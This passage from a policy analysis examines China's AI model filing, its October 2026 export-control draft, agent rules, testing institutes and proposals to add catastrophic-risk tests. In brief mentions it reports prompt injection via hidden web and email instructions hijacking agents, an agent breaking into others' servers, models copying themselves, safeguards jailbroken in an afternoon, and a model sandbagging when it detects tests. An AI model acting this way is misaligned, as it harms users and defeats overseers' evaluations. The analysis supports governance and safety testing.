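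By late July a commentary account run by state television was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience, and Cheung and Wang concluded in August that Beijing was "converging" on it. They also explain why the state would be reluctant to restrict open weights very much. Open weights let foreign developers improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power, and they give Chinese chipmakers models to design chips for. They also let Chinese government offices, banks and the military run models offline on classified data, without depending on a supplier who could cut them off.

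Schaefer of Trivium China notes that Xi Jinping, speaking at the World AI Conference a day after K3's launch, put encouraging open-source development first and safety second. Schaefer expected officials to compromise by allowing immediate online access to a new model but requiring a strict security assessment before its weights were released. The draft that the government published in the autumn was less strict.

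### The October 2026 export draft

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export. The catalogue has existed since 2001 and mostly covers industrial know-how. The July 2025 revision added battery technologies, according to CSET's translation of that version, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Beijing also used the catalogue to prevent an unapproved transfer of TikTok's technology abroad, according to Schaefer.

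The draft would ban exports of prohibited technologies and require companies to get a licence to export restricted ones. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among the prohibited items the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Tools that use AI to generate and mutate malicious code would also be prohibited, while AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would be restricted.

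The annex to the draft sets three thresholds for the weights of general models: 10²⁶ operations of training computation, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten models. In *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), DIGITIMES expects the draft to give Chinese AI companies expanding overseas clearer restrictions.

The Ministry of Commerce's export controls are meant to protect more than commercial secrets. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson says that non-state actors or other malicious groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and that the restrictions should help keep AI under human control. This is one of the few times a Chinese ministry has justified a legally binding measure by citing a risk close to catastrophic misuse.

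But the draft exempts most of the ways people abroad would get access to a model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes API access. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) gives the ministry's fuller explanation, which says the draft also excludes apps, websites and software that customers use online. The table compares the draft with the filing for a model that exceeds one of the three thresholds.

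| How the company provides the model | Filing with the CAC | October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot in mainland China | Required | Not an export |
| Use by the company's own staff in China | Not required | Not an export |
| API, app or website for customers abroad | Not required | Excluded |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Not required | Covered, but an automatic licence is possible |
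| Installation on a foreign customer's computers | Not required | Covered; needs a licence |
| Weights published for download | No clear requirement | Automatic licence; excluded once public |

The last row matters most for catastrophic risk. According to Xinhua, the ministry would give automatic licences to companies that release AI technology as open source, letting them basically export as soon as they report (即报即出). Technology that is already public, such as K3's weights, would fall outside the controls. A company could therefore need a non-automatic licence to install a model for one known customer in Jakarta, but only an automatic one to release the same model to everyone.

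This is reasonable if the aim is to promote Chinese open-source AI while protecting technology that companies keep secret. It is nearly the opposite of what would protect against a dangerous model, because the ministry could ask about the customer in Jakarta and stop the supply of later versions. It also differs from Chen's scheme, which would require a security assessment of frontier technology before open release. The ban on malicious-code technology might still stop the release of a model built for hacking. But the ministry says that companies could still export the great majority of AI technology freely, so it probably does not intend to apply the ban to general models that can write such code well.

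Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and in early December it still appeared to be a draft. However, one part has been in force since 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. They give details of the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. The ministry does not list safety test results among the main information required. It is also unclear how a company would register an open release, since the form is written for transfers to a particular recipient.

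The automatic licence could still be useful. If the final version keeps it, a developer would have to tell the state before publishing the weights of a very large model, which no rule clearly requires today. The CAC could then ask to test the model before publication, but the current draft gives it no time to do so.

### Would the thresholds have caught Kimi K3?

Without the exemption for open release, K3 would have exceeded at least one threshold, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and the limit is 2 trillion. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion, would also have exceeded that limit.

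K3 might well have stayed below the computing threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a piece of text the model learns from). If K3 used all its parameters for every token, it would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 6 trillion tokens, which is not many for a leading model. But very large models usually activate only a small share of their parameters for each token. With 50 billion active parameters, an illustrative figure, K3 would have needed more than 300 trillion tokens to reach the same total, far more than developers have usually reported. Further training could add to the total, but a threshold based only on computing power might have missed one of the most capable open models of its time.

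K3 came first on the coding leaderboard in July, but a ranking of general ability might have placed it lower. Neither rank would have lasted long, because companies release new models every few weeks.

A rank is also an odd measure of danger. If a dozen models could help somebody make a pathogen, at least two of them would fall outside the top ten. The catalogue has a similar problem. According to ifeng's transcript, the ministry's spokesperson promised to remove technologies from it once they are no longer advanced. That is sensible for trade secrets, since an outdated battery process needs no protection, but a model can still help somebody make a pathogen after a better one appears. The best argument for removing the model would be that people can already download something equally dangerous, so restricting it would achieve little.

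It is easier to count a model's parameters than to measure its capabilities, and a company knows the rough count before training starts. The count is therefore useful for deciding early which models deserve a closer look. But a company could stay below a threshold by designing a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, or by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, with little loss of ability. Specialised biological models tend to be much smaller than the leading chatbots and would probably fall below all three thresholds.

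### Agents in sensitive sectors

China has separate rules for agents, which could close part of the gap for tools that companies add after acceptance. The CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued these rules as opinions on 8 May 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. Under point 11, the CAC and the regulator of each sensitive sector are to decide where companies may use agents and to require filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the agencies rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting and supervision by platforms.

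This goes further than the large model filing in two ways. It does not depend on whether the public uses the agent, so a system used only by a power company's staff could still need a filing. It also provides for recalls, which the 2023 measures do not mention, although officials can already suspend a service. Other points call for research into testing agents, technology that can block harmful behaviour, and limits on what an agent may do without its user's permission. Several of these would help against loss of control as well as ordinary accidents.

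However, the opinions are a policy document, and most of this depends on rules and standards that regulators still have to write. Geopolitechs also reports that many Chinese experts consider the more dramatic fears about agents exaggerated, because people can always limit an agent's computing power, money and access, or switch it off. That argument is fair for an agent on a company's own servers, but less convincing for one that has broken into somebody else's, as happened in the summer of 2026.

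The bigger difficulty is that the strict rules depend on the sector. An agent that approves loans would need testing because banking is sensitive, but a general office agent would not, even if it ran on a more powerful model and could write and run any program its user asked for. These priorities suit bank customers, but the agent most likely to help with a large cyberattack may well be the one sold for office work. The response to OpenClaw also suggests that a recall would do nothing about an agent that people have installed on their own machines with open weights.

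### What a capability trigger would catch

The filing, the agent opinions and the export draft each apply according to who uses a model, in which sector, or whether the technology leaves the country, rather than what the model can do. The export draft comes closest to a capability test, since size, computing power and rank are all rough signs of ability.

The "public opinion" test in Article 17 clearly requires a homework app with a weak model and a million pupils to file. It does not cover a model that a dozen engineers use to find weaknesses in software, although that model could do far more damage if it were stolen. If the duty to file depended on capability, the homework app could go through a lighter procedure and the engineers' model would need a serious evaluation. The same rule would apply to a model that a company sells only to laboratories, serves only to foreigners, or plans to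 publish for download, and it would apply again when an update or a new tool made an accepted model much more capable.

Such a trigger would probably need two steps, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do before testing it. Regulators could use computing power or size to decide which models a company must report, preferably before it gives them to many of its own staff. They could then use benchmark results to decide which of these models need a full dangerous-capability evaluation. Small biological models would need a separate rule based on their purpose or training data.

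Even without any of this, the filing would eventually reach most leading Chinese models, since nearly all their developers run a public service at home. But it might reach them only after months of internal use, and it would apply to the company's own service rather than the weights. The CAC could fill some of the gap with informal requests, and large companies that depend on its goodwill would probably cooperate. The CAC began testing chatbots before launch by reading Article 17 more broadly, but it could not turn these requests into a general duty the same way, because Article 2 exempts models that the mainland public cannot use. The government would have to amend the measures or write a new rule.

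## Who would run the tests, and with what incentives

The fifth premise is that the testers would be competent and suitably motivated. If they missed the danger or had reasons to overlook it, the filing could achieve little even if a new rule extended it to every frontier model. The main difficulty with competence is that most of the known experience with dangerous-capability evaluations belongs to institutes that, unlike the CAC, cannot delay a launch.

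| Body | What it is | Relevant experience | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC and its provincial offices | Internet regulator | Testing chatbots' answers before launch | How many testers it has and what they know |
| Outside agencies | Said to test models for the CAC | Unknown | Their names |
| CNCERT | National cybersecurity emergency team | Warnings about attacks on agents | Whether it tests frontier models before release |
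| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Repeated tests of models and agents | Which model got which result |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute | Published tests for biology, cyberattacks and self-copying | Whether the CAC uses its results |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of existing institutes | Diplomacy and meetings | Its exact relationship to the government |

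### The CAC and its unnamed testers

The CAC's own skill is the hardest to judge. Some lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 said the CAC had handed the tests to outside agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. Such an agency might be a university department with expertise in machine learning, or a contractor that enters political questions and records the answers.

One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the filings and was considering sorting models by risk, so that only the riskier ones would go through the full procedure. By August 2024 it had accepted 190 models in total. In 2026 it has accepted about that many every four months, with shorter waits in Beijing. Outsiders cannot tell whether the CAC has found many more testers or spends less time on each model.

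If officials sorted models by capability, a small national team could handle the few that need a test for catastrophic risk. Provincial offices are less likely to do this work, because an office that receives a frontier model at most once a year has little reason to employ a virologist.

The CAC at least seems to be aware of the risks it would be looking for. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

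### Institutes that already test models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has much more of a public record. It has evaluated other organisations' AI systems since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that do work similar to the British and American AI safety institutes.

CAICT's test of fifteen code-writing models in July 2025 is a good example of what it can do. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, reports that nine of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most of the models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for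 cyberattacks.

CAICT has been less consistent in addressing the risks furthest from everyday use. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity, among other things. The results it published in 2025 covered only invented facts and the security of code models. In February 2026 it released a second version, which added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT also ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

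Its first results of 2026 were still useful. CAICT tested agents that run on users' devices and found that they seldom produced harmful content, but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Such agents would probably have passed a test based on the filing's question banks.

CNCERT, the national emergency response team for cybersecurity, knows more about cyberattacks than about AI models. In March 2026 it warned that hidden instructions in web pages could trick OpenClaw into leaking data. It then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. Its cybersecurity skills would help contain an agent that had broken out of a test, but would be of little use in judging a laboratory protocol.

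Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the broadest set of relevant tests, from biology to self-copying. But Elmgren and Guest describe its main aim as supporting the Chinese AI industry and producing technical breakthroughs, so it might be poorly placed to judge whether a leading Chinese model's launch should be delayed. The industry ministry's information security centre, which is building the benchmark based on 31 risks, has a similar problem.

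In March 2026 TC260 brought several of these bodies together in a new working group on AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre for evaluating information security. At the first meeting Zhou urged the group to anticipate frontier risks. The group is probably the best route for the laboratory's methods to enter the filing. But TC260's priorities for 2026, published a few days later, included agents, guardrails and risk grading, with no separate item for biological misuse.

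The China AI Safety and Development Association was not set up to test models, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), although it presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It was launched in February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, as a network of existing institutes to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Some members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, but Singer and colleagues found that the quality of those tests was sometimes unclear.

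The association's public work still seems to consist mostly of meetings. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion on evaluation and standards for critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Geopolitechs expected a planned world AI organisation to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. If that happens, the association would be even less likely to run a testing programme.

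Together, these bodies could probably build a decent cyber test fairly quickly, and then a test for loss of control. They look less prepared to test for biological risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory left biology out of its latest round, and there is little public sign that biologists have spent days testing a model or that anyone has run a laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran. China has plenty of people who could do this work, but somebody would have to recruit them and give them access to models before launch.

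### What developers test and publish

A developer can test its model months before any official sees it. In the industry's joint pledge of December 2024, companies promised to assess models before release. Zhang and colleagues report that they also promised to keep testing each model throughout its life, including red-teaming and checks on alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. Twenty-two companies have signed either the original pledge or its July 2025 update. Thirteen companies signed separate commitments on the safety of agents in February 2026.

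If companies run these tests, they publish very few of the results. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm found published safety results for only 31 models, and for only nine at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

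The count may make current practice look somewhat worse than it is. It goes back to 2021, when few people expected such disclosures, and it measures what companies publish, which may be less than what they test. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without releasing the results. Private tests can still make a model safer, but outsiders can't judge their quality.

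Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that China's frontier AI regulation does not require regular red-teaming. In Zhang's account, it depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on those researchers reporting problems to the government in time.

Some companies have recently done more. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of V4 Pro from Concordia AI for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the findings. That is a better arrangement than many auditors have.

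Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen the safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). It had good reason to, because among the models Z.ai compared, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3 on a test of turning real vulnerabilities into working attacks. The company worked with vetted security partners during the delay and published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

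Two weeks is a real cost in so fast a market, but Z.ai decided for itself when the testing was finished.

A published frontier safety policy would at least let outsiders see what result would have made the company wait longer. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had one, more than double the number at the start of the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Zhipu, now Z.ai, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish such a policy by February 2025, but missed the deadline. To hold Z.ai to its own limits, a regulator would first have to get the company to write them down.

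### Political mistakes are easier to see

An official who approves a chatbot may learn from a screenshot that it has insulted the country's leaders, on the same day it happens. But if the model explains how to grow a pathogen, the mistake of approving it will probably never be discovered, because most likely nobody will use the answer, and if somebody does, investigators may not trace the attack back to the model.

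An official with limited time therefore has a strong reason to spend it on politics. Specialists seem to share this priority. When CAICT and the technology company Ant Group examined DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, they found that 6 per cent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". CAICT highlighted this finding about content, although written-out reasoning is also one of the best places to look for signs of deception.

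A catastrophe would damage an official's career far more than a rude chatbot would, but the chance of one during any one official's tenure is small, while screenshots of bad chatbot replies are a weekly concern. Giving the tests to a separate team with its own budget and no responsibility for political content would be more reliable than counting on officials' fear of a catastrophe.

Governments elsewhere also tend to neglect rare harms in favour of frequent ones. But the British and American institutes that test for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities do not also have to police chatbots' political answers. The two jobs would compete under the Chinese filing, which is a particular weakness of using it to oversee catastrophic risk.

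### Endless delay, or a quick approval

Fear of blame could also make officials too cautious. Once a model has scored badly on a test for biological risk, no official will want to sign its approval. If the model later contributes to a disaster, the record will show who approved it, but if a useful model never launches, nobody can identify the people it would have helped. Drug regulators in every country face the same incentive to be too cautious.

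In China, the pressure is currently mostly to move quickly, and the CAC's record suggests that it would loosen a test rather than let a backlog keep growing. In spring 2024, it relaxed its security assessments for companies sending data abroad, partly because it could not keep up with the applications.

That record is somewhat reassuring for developers who fear endless delay, but it should worry anyone relying on the filing to stop a dangerous model. A test for catastrophic risk would be slower and more expensive than the data assessments, so it would be an obvious thing to cut when work piled up. A fixed deadline would protect companies from indefinite delay. But if a model scored badly and time ran out, the decision would have to go to someone more senior, because automatic approval would let the company get its model through just by waiting.

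### Preparing for the test

Companies everywhere train for the tests that matter to them. CAICT announces its test categories in advance, invites companies to register, and gives them certificates afterwards. Elmgren and Guest think companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because they can show customers a good score. This incentive helps a voluntary scheme attract companies, but it also gives them a reason to choose the tests and models that will make them look good.

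A good score under ordinary conditions may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves when people try to misuse it. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at three times its usual rate when testers tried to induce it. A company that had prepared only for ordinary questions would have missed most of the problem.

If the CAC made tests compulsory, companies could no longer choose which models to submit, but they would have even more reason to prepare for the questions. Testers could use fresh questions and change their methods of attack. Two bodies could also test the same model independently, since it would be harder for a company to prepare for both. None of these remedies depends on China's political system, and British and American testers need them too.

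### Results that nobody else can check

CAICT mostly omits model names from its results, so a software company trying to choose a safer model learns little. The CAC discloses less, since it publishes acceptances without scores.

The regulator would have good reasons to keep some details of the tests secret. If it published the biological questions, companies could train their models on them, and it clearly should not publish dangerous answers. But it could say which models it had tested, for which dangers, for how long, and with what broad result. Without at least that information, outsiders could not tell whether biological risks had been seriously tested or were just an item on a form.

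Outsiders can do some of the checking for open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that included a test of how often hidden instructions in emails, calendar events and documents could hijack the model into carrying out an attacker's task. Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for this. Foreign testers can therefore catch some of what a Chinese regulator misses or hides, but usually only after the weights are released, and they cannot test a model that never leaves the company.

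Other governments also withhold test results, often for the same reasons. Secrecy is a harder problem in China because journalists, courts and opposition politicians have much less chance of forcing the results out. It would also make it harder for countries to recognise each other's evaluations, an idea Zhou wants TC260's new group to explore. A foreign government is unlikely to accept a Chinese test result it cannot examine.

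### When the state wants the capability

The state can learn from a cyber test both that a model is dangerous and that it might be useful. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. A government that learned of such an ability before launch could have the flaws repaired, or exploit some of them first. Exploiting them would give it a reason to delay the model's public release for as long as the advantage lasted.

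Testing does not look strongly separated from security work. TC260's working group includes a police institute, and according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, people affiliated with the Ministry of Public Security helped write a CAICT report on AI safety governance.

The filing would probably give the state little access it doesn't already have. Its agencies can download open weights, as anyone can, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse a request for early access to a closed model. Testing would add danger mainly because the state would get results before launch, and a good evaluation describes in detail which attacks work. The state would presumably be less tempted to exploit results about biological weapons, because a pathogen that spreads could also infect China's own 1.4 billion people.

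British and American testing bodies also belong to governments with intelligence services, so all state testing of cyber capabilities has this problem. Countries differ in how easily a company, a court or a newspaper could object. Limiting who receives the detailed results, and requiring testers to report flaws to the people who can repair them, would reduce the risk in any country. It is hard to see who would enforce these rules against China's security agencies.

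### Safety powers and censorship

If the CAC gained powers to deal with pathogens, it could end up using them for political control. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference points out that official language about AI safety can already include political control. A rule against "catastrophic" or "extreme" risks could be interpreted just as broadly if nobody defined those terms.

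The additional harm would be limited for public chatbots, since the CAC can already refuse a service over its political answers. The change would be larger if the filing were extended to models that companies use internally, sell to laboratories or offer only abroad, because an official given access to such a model for a biological test could easily ask it about Tiananmen as well.

Some of the technical work would serve both safety and censorship. A method that stops users from getting a model to help with a pathogen will often stop them from getting it to discuss a banned subject. Foreign researchers who share jailbreak tests with Chinese regulators, hoping to prevent a pandemic, could also help make censorship harder to get round. Tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can troubleshoot an experiment or copy itself, are much less useful to a censor, so sharing those instead would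 reduce this risk.

A narrow legal list of dangers and a testing body with no power over content would help too. Neither would bind the Communist Party if it wanted something else. But the censorship already exists, and the CAC has expanded the filing several times without needing catastrophic risk as a reason. The objection is therefore strongest against giving the CAC access to models it cannot now see, and fairly weak against adding a test for biological risks to its existing examination of chatbots.

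## Proposals to add catastrophic-risk tests to the filing

The most detailed plan for extending the filing comes from Zhang and colleagues, six researchers at universities in China, Britain and the United States, who presented it at a conference in Montreal in June 2026. They would keep the existing steps and add two conditions for acceptance. The company would have to submit a frontier safety policy with its other documents, and its model would have to pass catastrophic-risk tests as well as the content tests.

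### A safety policy and a new set of tests

A frontier safety policy consists mainly of if-then promises. A company names a dangerous capability, explains how it will test for it, and says what it will do when a model reaches a certain level of that capability. For example, the company might promise to check customers' identities and guard the model's weights more closely against theft once the model can guide a novice through growing a virus. Zhang and colleagues also want the policy to include a plan for emergencies.

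At a minimum, the policy would name several levels of capability above the current model's and the safeguards the company would add at each. The company would therefore choose its safeguards before it had a finished product to sell, when it would have less reason to be lenient with itself. A year later, officials could compare the next model's test results with the policy.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to run Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations on every new frontier model and report the results. The laboratory would first have to update its biological tests.

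The proposal leaves open who would set the thresholds. Developers might choose their own, as they do in California, or regulators might require particular safeguards at fixed levels. If a company sets its own thresholds, its model presumably passes once the company has put in place the safeguards required by its policy, and the company could make passing easy by setting the thresholds very high. If regulators set them, they need numbers that experiments can support, and Hong and colleagues' trial suggests such numbers are hard to find. TC260 could perhaps fix the list of dangers and some minimum safeguards, and let each company propose and defend its own thresholds.

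Zhang and colleagues admit that safety policies work best against dangers people can foresee and measure, and that they depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their promises. They add that combining company self-assessment with government oversight could have the faults of both, since companies may underreport problems and officials may impose rigid requirements.

Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and committed to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, citing collective action problems (roughly, that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on). Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to make such policies compulsory. But a compulsory policy would have the same problem if the company could rewrite it whenever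 a threshold became inconvenient, so the company would need the CAC's approval for any change that weakened it.

A legal duty would probably matter more in China than in the United States. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had all broken their Seoul promise to publish a safety policy by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk, who has visited several Chinese AI companies, got the impression that their researchers intend to make models exactly as safe as the law requires and give safety no further thought. If this is right, voluntary pledges will achieve little, but companies might respond quickly to a new item on the list of required documents.

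### The link with emergency planning

Much of the political case for the proposal is that it would do something China's leaders have already asked for. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, which TC260 also used in its guidelines for generative AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each phase, but the amended filing would require only some of them.

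| Phase | Suggested measures | What the amended filing would add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Thresholds with planned safeguards; common benchmarks; channels for sharing warnings | Thresholds and safeguards |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular capability tests, including uplift studies; a watch for suspicious requests and for AI systems copying themselves | Tests before launch, and later ones if the policy promises them |
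| Response and rescue | Fixing a dangerous model or cutting off access to it; reporting to the authorities | Only what the company's emergency plan covers |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that look for causes and not culprits; updated policies; rehearsals | Nothing specific |

Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes, which limit the losses. They also compare capability tests to the seismic monitoring behind earthquake warnings. The second comparison is weaker because a seismometer registers an earthquake whether or not anyone cooperates, while a capability test works only if the company hands over the right model and the testers find a way to bring out what it can do.

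One suggestion for the monitoring phase is for cloud providers to watch their data centres for signs that an AI system is copying itself, and to cut off its access to hardware. This would not need the filing. It could catch an internal model or a modified open-weight model, neither of which has to be filed, if it was running on a large provider's machines.

There is also a diplomatic argument for the proposal. Chinese leaders regularly call for international cooperation on AI safety, and foreign governments would have more reason to take these calls seriously if China's own developers had to follow rules on catastrophic risk.

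### One model through both filings

Suppose a company in Beijing finishes training a frontier model in January. Without safeguards, the model is very good at finding mistakes in virology protocols and can turn software flaws into working attacks. The safeguards make it refuse nearly all direct requests for either, but a skilled person can get around the refusals in an afternoon. The company's engineers start using the model immediately, and the company wants to launch a chatbot in May, publish the weights in June and switch to an upgraded version in September.

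| Stage | Filing now | Amended filing |
|---|---|---|
| January: internal use | No duty to file | No duty to file, though an earlier policy may promise tests |
| March: company's tests | Content and refusal tests; the model passes | The same, plus capability tests, which reveal high scores |
| March: documents | Self-assessment, keyword list, test questions and so on | The same, plus the safety policy and the new results |
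| April: official tests | Officials question the chatbot and like its answers | Testers also examine a version without safeguards and attack the safeguards |
| May: decision | CAC accepts | CAC accepts or demands stronger safeguards, depending on the thresholds |
| June: weights | No clear duty to ask anyone | No clear duty to ask anyone |
| September: upgrade | Company reassesses the model itself | The same, unless its policy promises new tests |

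The first difference comes in March. At present, the company may know that its model is good at hacking, but it doesn't have to tell the CAC. Under the amended filing, it would have to include the test results, so officials would know about the danger even if they still accepted the model.

Whether the decision in May changes depends on the thresholds. If the company had set its biological threshold at the ability to guide a novice through the whole process of making a virus, it would report a high score and launch on time, because benchmarks cannot show that a model has this ability. But if regulators had set the threshold at outperforming specialists in troubleshooting protocols, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards first. If it did so and got the chatbot accepted in July, by which time a skilled attacker needed three weeks to get round the refusals, the two-month delay would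 have brought a real improvement.

The company could then undo most of this protection by publishing the weights, because users can retrain the model not to refuse. The CAC's one chance to prevent this would be while the chatbot was waiting for acceptance, when officials could ask the company to promise not to release the weights, or to test them separately before releasing them. Officials would have much less leverage after acceptance, and they would be too late if the company published the weights before filing.

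The amended filing might have some effect in January too. A safety policy normally covers a whole company, so the one filed with the company's previous chatbot could commit it to testing every new model before engineers use it. It is unclear whether the CAC could punish a breach involving a model that Article 2 exempts, but the company would at least have to explain the breach the next time it filed.

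Both procedures would give the same result for some other models. A weak homework app would pass both, and a specialised biological model sold only to laboratories would not have to go through either. A frontier model that detected the tests and lowered its performance in response could also pass both.

### Are new standards enough?

American officials faced a similar problem in 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic first gave it to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Several writers have since asked what Beijing would do when a Chinese company builds a comparable model.

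The independent researcher Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, argued that Beijing would need very little. Extending the security assessment from content to capabilities "requires no new legal theory, only new standards", which would define what triggers a review and what evidence a company must file. Hogue-Spears expects three additions:

- Companies would disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities.
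- They would face tighter controls when they retrained a model or connected it to new tools.
- The registration would set conditions on who may use the model.

The second addition would catch the September upgrade in the example above, while Zhang and colleagues' proposal would catch it only if the company's policy promises new tests. The third would give officials a middle option between accepting a model for everyone and sending it back. They could, for instance, open its biological functions only to verified laboratories.

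Hogue-Spears is right about the law for public services, because Article 17 requires a security assessment without saying what it must cover. But new standards would change only what a company files, not who has to file. The company still would not have to file in January, and it would still be unclear whether it had to ask anyone in June.

In a July 2026 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan said he expects the CAC to start by adding cyber tests to the content tests, and that he thinks this has begun. After a recent CAC campaign against misuse of AI, MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code.

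The politics also seem to be moving toward adding such tests. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that the minister of state security published his September warning about American models in the CAC's own journal. But the first danger he listed was to political security. His warning would give CAC officials good reason to add cyber tests, but not to spend less time on politics.

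The existing filing channel would work well for tests of cyber danger, but the content-testing method is less suitable. Companies know where to send their test results, and officials already get accounts and API access. Sheehan contrasts this with the months American officials spent working out who was in charge. A question bank can check whether a model refuses to write ransomware, which is roughly what the MiniMax safeguards address. But Kevin Xu, the other guest, said that the new feature of models like Mythos is their ability to carry out projects of 10, 20 or 50 steps over hours or weeks. Measuring that requires simulated networks and a model with its tools switched on. Sheehan also notes that China has no equivalent of the British or American testing institutes that has built up this expertise.

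A cyber test would not necessarily lead to the others. Sheehan sees a big difference between worrying that a model is good at finding bugs and worrying that people could lose control of a very advanced system, and he doubts that the first leads naturally to the second. But a cyber test could make the others easier to add. Once the CAC had secure test environments and access to model versions without safeguards, it could use both to check whether a model copies itself, and use the same access to run biological benchmarks. Biological tests would still need their own experts and someone in government who wanted the results.

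Sheehan's account also weakens the case that the filing already works like a licence. Sheehan says that in 2023 companies held models back for three to six months, and the first approvals were essentially licences. Since then, approvals have become more like registration, though with a heavy burden of testing, which is closer to the legal scholar Zhang's account. The CAC can still withhold acceptance but may no longer be used to doing so, and a catastrophic-risk test would require it to refuse or delay filings from some of the country's best-known companies.

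Informal contact might make up for some of this. Sheehan says that, at least until a year or two ago, the CAC held weekly meetings with companies' policy staff. He and Xu both thought it very unlikely that a Chinese company would release a far stronger model without warning the regulator. But such a warning would help only if the company had noticed what its model could do.

### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

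A few days after the podcast, four ChinaTalk staff members published their own guesses in an article also titled *China's Mythos Moment*. They wrote three stories about GLM 6, an imagined Z.ai model as capable as Mythos.

In the first scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of launch, as it did with earlier models. Security specialists then discover what the model can do, and Beijing accepts the damage but checks later models more strictly. In the second, the CAC runs a Chinese version of Project Glasswing. Ministries and important state companies get the model first, other trusted companies get it months later, and the public eventually gets a weakened version. In the third, the state keeps the full model for itself, partly to attack other countries' networks, and lets Z.ai sell a weakened one.

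The probabilities are the contributors' personal opinions, and none of them says that a formal method lies behind the numbers.

| Contributor | Open release | Staged access | Secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
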